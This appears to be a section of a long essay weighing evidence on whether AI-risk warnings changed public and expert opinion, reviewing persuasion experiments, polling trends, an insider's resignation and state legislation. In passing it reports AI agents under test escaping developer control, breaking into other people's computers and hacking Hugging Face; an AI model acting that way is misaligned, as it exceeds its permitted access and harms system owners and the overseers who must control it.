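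Training on human feedback is probably the most important technique to come out of this small community, and every major language model now relies on it. It also helped turn programs that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay for, which fits Nielsen's argument that alignment work speeds up AI by making it more attractive. Defenders and critics of the warnings can therefore both cite the technique.

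Fear of AI also led the founders to plan safeguards inside companies, but these have not lasted as well as the research. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind. Musk attended the board's first meeting, in 2015, and decided it was a façade meant to slow regulation. For OpenAI, Altman proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" before anyone released something dangerous. The company later gave its nonprofit's board a duty to humanity rather than to investors. That board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within four days, and most of the board's members were gone. The board had not cited safety as its reason, but the episode showed how little power it had over a popular chief executive.

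Evidence about recruits comes mainly from individual stories. Bostrom told Ough about a man with a doctorate from Yale Law School who came to the institute as an unpaid intern and replaced the paper in the coffee machine. Students at MIT told Alexander that Harry Potter fan fiction had led them to AI safety. Such stories show that books and essays can change careers, but not how often they do. Finding out would require asking a representative sample of safety researchers what first interested them and what they would be doing otherwise, though the second question is harder to answer.

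Altman's remark that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" is the same kind of evidence as a safety researcher's memory of the essay that changed their life. Anyone who counts such memories as successes for the outreach should also count Altman's remark against it. Some readers have supported both safety work and AI development. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky, and has since funded safety research and invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

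Whether the warnings did more good than harm depends partly on what kind of work alignment needs. Suppose that without them, superintelligence would have arrived in 2044 and 20 people would have worked on safety from 2014 until then, for a total of 600 years of work. If the warnings brought superintelligence forward by five years but raised the average number of researchers to 400, the total is 10,000 years of work. That is a large net gain if the researchers can divide the problem among themselves, but if each discovery has to wait for the one before it, the extra people help much less and the five lost years may matter more.

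## Whether articles, talks and books change minds: the experiments

Unlike Musk and Altman, most readers left no emails showing what the warnings meant to them. The best way to learn how an article or talk affects people is therefore to question them before and after it, and preferably to compare them with similar people who never saw it. Several researchers have tried this since 2016. Most of these researchers want the public to take the danger seriously, many of their samples are small, and none tested a whole book.

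### Seven news items and 350 readers

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch nonprofit that places op-eds, recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It showed each of seven news items to 50 of them. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a person as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up.

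| Item | Share with higher awareness | Rise in mean estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME (Barten and Yampolskiy) | – | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

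With 50 readers, the margin of error on a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the 48% for Yudkowsky's article could be anything from 34% to 62%. The margin on a difference between two items is wider, about 19 points here. The Economist's 4-point lead over Yudkowsky's article is well within that margin, Yudkowsky's 18-point lead over Fox News falls just short of it, and The Economist's 22-point lead over Fox News just exceeds it. But seven items make 21 pairs, so about one pair would be expected to exceed the margin by chance even if there were no real differences.

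Pooling the surveys makes the comparison more reliable. The two Fox News items raised awareness in about 30% of 100 people, and the four most successful items did so in about 49% of 200. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real, although choosing the most successful items after seeing the results tends to exaggerate it.

The Observatory attributes the differences in effect to how much participants trusted the outlet. More than 80% had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. This is plausible, but the items also differed in content, and some of the more successful ones featured professors or famous people. Trust in the outlet also cannot explain why two articles in the same magazine raised the estimated chance of extinction by different amounts, 11 points and 4. Otto Barten, who founded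 the Observatory, wrote the less successful article with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The 7-point gap may be due to chance, since the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 50 would be about 8 points if individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points.

Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, though with clear exceptions. For example, a Washington Post article raised it much less than a Salon article of similar length.

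The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the size of the samples. People who have just read that AI may kill everyone are likely to mention AI when asked to name possible causes of extinction, whether or not they believe the article. Only about 12% had mentioned it beforehand, so the figure could rise a lot. Participants could also guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

An earlier round, in December 2022, had the same weakness. It tested ten items on 500 Americans and Dutch people. Awareness increased in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and the mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

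### What a comparison group reveals

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested eleven arguments on about 570 Americans in a series of quick polls, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it, read one argument, and estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy, which had the same introduction about a threat to humanity as the others but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

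The music argument did better than two of the ten real arguments at raising people's estimates, and readers rated it the third most compelling of all. The real arguments raised the average estimate by 1.3 points. In the main poll of about 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate and 15% (about 75) lowered it. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in fifteen. Grace calls the polls "small and scrappy", but they are a good reason not to credit an article with every rise in estimates that follows it.

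Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Many of those who lowered them still called the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates tended to rise. Newspapers usually give a critic the last word in a story about extinction, so ordinary coverage is unlikely to work as well for campaigners as an op-ed they wrote themselves.

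The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement relies almost entirely on it. A commenter suggested that many participants had learned from it that experts were less worried than they were. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but their own initial estimates had averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The same figure might well alarm a reader whose initial estimate was zero.

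In September 2016 Scott Alexander had run a much larger experiment on the readers of his blog to learn whether his own introduction to AI risk was better than other people's. He used the last digit of each person's date of birth to assign them one of four essays on the subject or, as a placebo, an essay on whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names. In his call for volunteers, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he told people to stop reading if their essay bored them, but 70% said they had finished it.

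Alexander reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) that overall concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. People who had read about AI were significantly more concerned than the placebo group, and he found no significant difference between the four essays. Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of them, estimated that his was about a fifth as long as the others, so the result is some evidence against the idea that longer pieces persuade more.

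A commenter objected that readers who admired Alexander might have given the answers they thought he wanted. Alexander had partly guarded against this by asking only half of them for their views beforehand, so the other half had no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar answers afterwards. But this does not rule out that readers answered to please him, since anyone could tell what most of the essays were meant to persuade them of.

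After reading, these readers on average rated the likelihood that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 7.1 out of 10, but the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year at only 5.2. Nine years later, Collier criticized Yudkowsky and Soares on much the same point, how quickly AI would become superintelligent.

Johanna Roniger ran the most useful of the controlled experiments for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three versions of an article on how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version was frightening, another stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. She describes the results in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*.

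The frightening version raised people's view of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Each group had about 300 people, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. The frightening version also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three versions increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though not by a statistically significant margin, and Roniger thinks this is partly because its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work.

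MIRI wants readers to accept a drastic halt, and the frightening article did the most to build support for the closest policy to a halt that Roniger asked about. But readers also found that article less credible, which fits the worry of MIRI's critics. Roniger used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts may have mattered. She also admits that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and in a separate comment she said it was hard to base solid recommendations on this study alone.

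Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had a similarly modest effect on fears of catastrophe.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterwards, so the speaker and his interviewer were also the researchers.

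About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody did much to stop the companies. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, the smallest rise it could show, because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide.

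Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. The ratio compares two explanations for why, of the 35 people who moved, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If each person was equally likely to move up or down, the chance of any particular sequence of 29 ups and 6 downs is 0.5³⁵, about 1 in 34 billion. If each had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up, the rate that fits the data best, the chance is (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, about 1 in 9.2 million, which is 3,734 times as high.

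This ratio overstates the evidence, because its rate was chosen to fit the same data. A fairer comparison with the coin toss treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance, which lowers the ratio to about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that the audience's views did not shift at random.

The calculation leaves out the 54 people who did not move and does not measure how far the others did. It would also give the same result if all 29 who moved up had done so to please the speaker and changed back afterwards. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but do not remove it. The ratio also does not show how people who would never attend such a talk would respond. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement.

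The results by prior knowledge are more interesting:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The pattern is regular, but the 60% at the top comes from nine people and the 20% at the bottom from two, which is too few to conclude that the talk made experts less worried. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when listeners who had just met several unfamiliar arguments might have decided that they knew less than they had thought.

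In Grace and Young's polls, objections with no reply turned people against the argument. At Harvard, people heard Kestin's objections along with Soares's answers and on average still moved towards Soares, which is encouraging for anyone planning such an event. A commenter on AI Impacts' results had suggested testing an argument followed by an objection and then a response. The Harvard survey doesn't quite do this, because no similar audience heard the talk without the questions.

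### What newcomers and experts respond to

Newcomers plausibly change their views most because they have the most to learn from a 13-minute talk, but other evidence is less clear. In Alexander's experiment, people who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for readers in general, but the difference could easily have been chance. Only about 2% of his readers were real newcomers who had never heard of the debate.

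AI researchers know how the systems work but not necessarily the arguments for fearing them. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The people least familiar with such terms tended to be the least worried. Among those who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

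Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, explaining the subject should reduce it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Alexander found a stronger correlation between knowledge and concern among his readers, but offered the alternative explanation that people study a subject because they already think it matters.

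Field also tested the idea directly by giving each person one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the problem of alignment
- Bill Joy's famous essay about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED news story that mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI, for comparison

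Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance, and the readings did not differ significantly in their effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One person dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a trend. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a real effect of moderate size. Of the 1,090 people he emailed, 111 took part, and they may have had firmer opinions than most.

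For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, published in December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published machine-learning papers to rate introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The participants rated a series of posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt highest and an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. They wanted evidence from experiments and preferred to hear it from other researchers. They disliked philosophy and any emphasis on fear.

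Steinhardt's posts would not necessarily persuade them best, however. Several commenters pointed out that his series hardly mentions extinction, so it is easy for a sceptic to agree with. One guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on with their career unaffected. Researchers may mark an introduction down because it expresses concern about extinction. The lack of experimental evidence is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, because anyone writing for AI researchers can now describe the agents that escaped from their developers' control.

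Even a good explanation can annoy a reader it was not meant for. In his essay for Alexander's experiment, Cantor anticipates the objection that a clever machine would see that paperclips are a stupid goal, and asks the reader why they think so. One reader who had never thought so gave up at that sentence, because Cantor had told them what they were thinking "and you got it wrong". Cantor replied that he had expected most people to hold this view, and that it was the main obstacle to persuading them. Some people do hold it, since the same objection was raised under Bostrom's interview on his publisher's website. Answering it risks insulting readers who know the subject, but leaving it unanswered will lose some who are new to it.

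### Whether nearer dangers persuade better

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about jobs and children instead. They want the public to demand AI regulation, including rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and think years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to produce this demand.

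Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

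This method is good at ranking messages, since people cannot call everything important. But a ranking doesn't show how well any message works, because one theme would still come first even if all 18 messages had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after, so a person may have chosen a message about jobs because they were already worried about their own job. And three sentences are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. A single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled the mental health theme well below the middle.

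The survey therefore supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. When Americans have to choose, they say that messages about jobs and children are more likely to make them act than messages about extinction. But people in the focus groups, though they cared deeply about their jobs, rarely saw a political remedy and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also offer three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with what touches their own lives. These reasons come from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that the findings apply to AI. The claim about death is hard to reconcile with Roniger's experiment, in which the most frightening article raised concern the most. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television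 film about nuclear war, as having mobilised the public. In a footnote they explain that viewers in 1983 could still picture ruined cities because of the Second World War. That may explain why the film felt real, but it doesn't explain why a film about mass death didn't put viewers off.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), by Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, describes a program that helps people write a story about how a future event would affect them personally. The researchers tested it on subjects other than AI, with about 1,000 Americans in a study on cuts to science funding and about 900 in one on cyberattacks against satellites. The danger felt closer to people who wrote their own story than to those who read an expert's, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. A shift of that size would move an average person above about 64% of the comparison group.

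It changed their views on policy much less consistently. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding, and the smaller effect disappeared when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared it with writing about something unrelated. They suggest that science funding is the more polarising subject. The effects were generally larger for people who knew little about the topic, as they were at Harvard. Making a danger personal may therefore help, but readers can feel that a danger is close without wanting the government to do anything new about it.

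Campaigners may be able to warn about near and distant dangers together. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. This order gives listeners a reason to believe the last part. The hack had not yet happened when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey in 2025.

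A text's subject seems to matter more than its wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* found that describing an AI as if it had a mind, which critics often say misleads the public, had at most modest immediate effects on people's opinions, including on whether humans risk losing control of AI. Participants gave their views before and after reading passages with more or less of this language.

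Trippenbach and colleagues admit that leading with jobs and children is risky, because politicians might stop at age limits and parental controls. They hope that laws passed to protect children from chatbots will also include independent audits and safety tests, which regulators can later use against greater dangers. The survey measured which messages people prefer, so it cannot show which laws would follow.

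### A month later

These experiments suggest that a single article or talk usually raises concern a little among people who agree to pay attention, though part of the measured rise is probably politeness or the memory of what they have just read. Only Alexander surveyed participants again later to see whether the effect lasted. After a month, it was still about two-thirds as large as on the first day, and every group that had read about AI remained significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

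However, only 2,347 of his 3,627 participants answered the second time. A commenter wondered whether the missing third had found the subject too unpleasant to think about again, and whether their absence could explain the whole effect. It could not explain the original rise, which Alexander measured in a single sitting. But it could make the effect look more durable than it was, if people who had lost interest in AI were less likely to answer again. His volunteers also read a blog that often discussed AI, so some will have had reminders during the month that a reader of The Economist would not.

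The effects of conversation may last longer than those of reading. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually about the risks of advanced AI. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, by people who liked the project enough to respond again, and there was no comparison group. The Observatory's founders had also come to think that most persuasion happens in conversation, but individual interviews can't reach a whole electorate.

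Those 15% are almost the only evidence in this work that anyone acted. Roniger asked people whether they intended to read more about the risks or discuss them over the next six months, and the frightening and hopeful articles both made them slightly more likely to say yes. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. Neither study checked whether people followed through, and telling a survey that you will write to your representative is much easier than doing it.

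A better experiment would not be very expensive. If 2% of people contact a politician about AI in a given six months, and reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubles this to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. MIRI gave away almost that many electronic copies for the book's first anniversary. If the next giveaway draws more requests than there are copies, MIRI could choose the recipients by lottery, then ask both winners and losers six months later whether they had contacted a politician. The result would apply only to people who wanted the book.

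## Public opinion and legislation: what changed and how much the outreach explains

Experiments can show how one article affects its readers. To learn whether a decade of warnings has changed opinion across a whole country, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly over the years, and they have seldom done that with AI. Our World in Data, a website that tracks long-run trends, has pointed out that comparable opinion data on AI is rare.

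### The awareness curve

The Existential Risk Observatory has one of the few series about extinction. It uses the same question as in its tests of news items, which asks for the three likeliest causes of human extinction without mentioning AI. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware, so the result measures unprompted awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys, shown here beside some of what happened before each one:

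| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 3 | ChatGPT's release on 30 November |
| April 2023 | 12% | 4 | GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's TIME article |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4 | The Center for AI Safety's statement, Altman's firing and return |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 | Resignations at OpenAI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
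| August 2026 | 34% | 5 | Growing opposition to data centres, the escaped AI agents |

The margins of error assume 300 people in each survey, the number the Observatory gives. The rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller increases are less certain. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise, and the latest rise of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7 points.

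The Observatory also thinks awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this conclusion the more speculative one. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that, the same pace as in the first months after ChatGPT came out. The difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the change of pace may not be real.

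The level is less reliable than the trend. The participants are paid volunteers from Prolific. Otto Barten, the Observatory's founder, called the method rough when he reported the December 2025 result, because some people did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. A flaw in the method would distort the trend only if it grew over time. Many studies about AI, including the Observatory's own, use Prolific, so its regular participants may now think about AI more than other people do.

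A more careful survey in Britain found less awareness. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 adults. It also used Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the British population by age, education, vote and other characteristics. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25% for asteroids and other events in space. The Observatory had found 15% for AI in the United States a few months earlier, though some of the gap may be a real difference between the countries.

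In August 2025, a month before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and 16% chose robots or AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). More people usually pick AI from a list than name it unaided. In Britain, 17% picked it from YouGov's list in 2023, almost twice the share that Rethink Priorities found without a list. It is therefore odd that the Observatory found 24% of Americans naming AI unaided four months after YouGov's American poll. Awareness may have jumped that autumn, when the book came out. But an unusual sample could also explain the gap, and so could the format, since the Observatory asks for three answers and YouGov's respondents chose about two on average.

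Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why a list helps. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction, or may have thought of it but worried about looking silly. If embarrassment is the main reason, some of the Observatory's rise could come from people who already feared AI and are now willing to say so. Soares would count that as a success, since he wrote of a logjam in which people hide their alarm because others do.

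### Concern, wording and priorities

Polls that ask about AI directly find much more worry. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, the figure was 73%.

The 27-point difference between the two figures doesn't show a rise of that size, because Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, and another because it would be terrible, however unlikely.

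The fairest comparison uses polls from one pollster. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This split makes it harder to credit the book for the rise, because Yudkowsky and Soares had courted both sides and Soares had appeared on Steve Bannon's podcast. It looks more like ordinary partisanship, given that the Trump administration champions AI and resists rules on it. But partisanship could also hide some persuasion, if loyalty kept some conservatives from becoming more worried.

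A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 found a smaller divide. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports the headline result. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. Overall, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

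Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives that a pollster offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that companies should pause AI development. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. These results are more encouraging for moderate campaigners than for MIRI, which thinks that slowing down will not be enough. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The public seems to agree with Nielsen, who had argued for emphasising the power that AI gives its users.

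Many people have not thought these opinions through. Android Central, a technology website, reported on a YouGov survey for Yahoo in October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. In the same survey, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can believe both, since a machine less intelligent than people could start a nuclear war, but most of the researchers' warnings are about machines more intelligent than people.

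People who expect AI to cause human extinction don't necessarily give it much weight when they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken in late May and early June 2026. 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. 25% expected extinction but did not rank AI, so only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked it. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI, hardly more than the one in eighteen among everyone else. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and points to abortion, where opinion moved sharply against the Republicans only after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

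### Why the curve cannot isolate the book

The Observatory's surveys are too far apart to separate one cause from another. The first came just after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier survey to compare it with. The second came a few weeks after the TIME article, but also after GPT-4, the pause letter and four months of public excitement about chatbots. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published on 16 September 2025, about 17 months into the 20-month gap between the third and fourth surveys, so the whole 9-point rise could have happened before the book came out.

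The book's likely effect is too small for surveys of this size to detect, even if they had been more frequent. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so one percentage point is about 2.7 million people. If 250,000 Americans had read the book and all of them had started naming AI as a result, awareness would have risen by only 0.1 points. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares reached many more people. If 5 million American adults had watched one and half of them (about the share in the Observatory's most successful experiments) had then named AI for the first time, awareness would have risen by just under one point. To have a good chance of detecting a change that small, the Observatory would need around 29,000 people in each survey.

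We therefore can't tell from the curve whether the campaign had any effect. A better test would use the book's translations. A pollster could ask the same question every month in Germany and in a similar country without its own edition, starting before the German edition appears. News about AI would reach both countries, so a rise in Germany alone would be some evidence that the book had an effect.

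The Observatory guesses that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention they got, caused the rise in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted within roughly a week of each other that models they were testing had escaped and got into other people's computers. The Observatory does not credit the book, even though it exists to raise awareness and would benefit from crediting outreach, so its guess is believable.

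Outreach may still have affected how people understood those events. Someone who had never heard of rogue AI could have taken the break-ins for an ordinary story about hackers, while someone who had watched an interview with Soares might have connected them with extinction. In that case, the warnings and the incidents would share the credit. Pollsters could look for this effect by asking people what they had heard about the risk before July 2026, though such memories are unreliable.

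### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He urged other AI researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). That figure is probably a count of views, which can include several from the same person.

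Insiders had warned the public before, but drew much less attention. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, and his post got 6.1 million views, about a sixteenth as many as Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in two days.

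The comparison is useful because the speakers were so alike. If similar warnings can have such different audiences, much of the difference must come from circumstances. But Lichtenberg slightly overstates the similarity in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", which an outsider could read as a quarrel about management, while Coxon said that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon's bluntness may have helped, as MIRI would expect, but Sharma's warning was hardly timid and few people saw it.

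Coxon's status as an insider doesn't explain his success either, since Leike was more senior. Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence.

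More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and founders of Anthropic, had already signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Unlike the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which named a danger without proposing a remedy, the letter proposed one, though it was much milder than MIRI's. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for AI's rapid rise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

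Lichtenberg puts most weight on opposition to data centres. That opposition barely existed when Leike resigned. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. On this view, the public was already angry with the AI companies and ready to believe the worst of them.

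That is plausible, but the best survey of the change only partly supports it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, most of them the same people both times. Its panel was randomly selected, unlike Prolific's volunteers. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, but people did not become more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a fall that may be chance, and support for more regulation hardly changed. The second round ended on 19 July, probably too early to capture much of the reaction to the escaped agents. Their escape may have done more than electricity bills to make people receptive to Coxon.

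Coxon may also have been lucky. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, which leads more of them to repeat it. In a related process, the information cascade, even sensible people can end up copying each other. Suppose a warning is as likely to be sound as not, and each person's private hunch about it is right two times in three. The first two people to see it think it is sound and share it. The third has the opposite hunch. The first two hunches make the odds 4 to 1 that the warning is sound, and the third person's own hunch halves them to 2 to 1, so it is still reasonable to share the warning. Everyone who comes later is in the same position, so shares after the first two add no evidence that the warning is sound.

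As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right, or of how well earlier books and articles had prepared people. This also suggests that campaigners should be slow to draw lessons from a single success. If luck decides which warning spreads, making many attempts may matter more than perfecting one, and Leike's and Sharma's posts did not necessarily fail because they were worse.

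### What legislators did, and why

Officials' opinions changed at about the same time as the public's, and the cause is just as uncertain. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the TIME article all appeared between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but say they cannot rule out other influences.

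The officials also wanted rules on problems other than extinction. Stricter data privacy was the most popular policy they were asked about, with 80% in favour. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. The new laws covered areas such as police use of AI, privacy, pornography and faked political advertisements. This is some evidence against critics' fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms.

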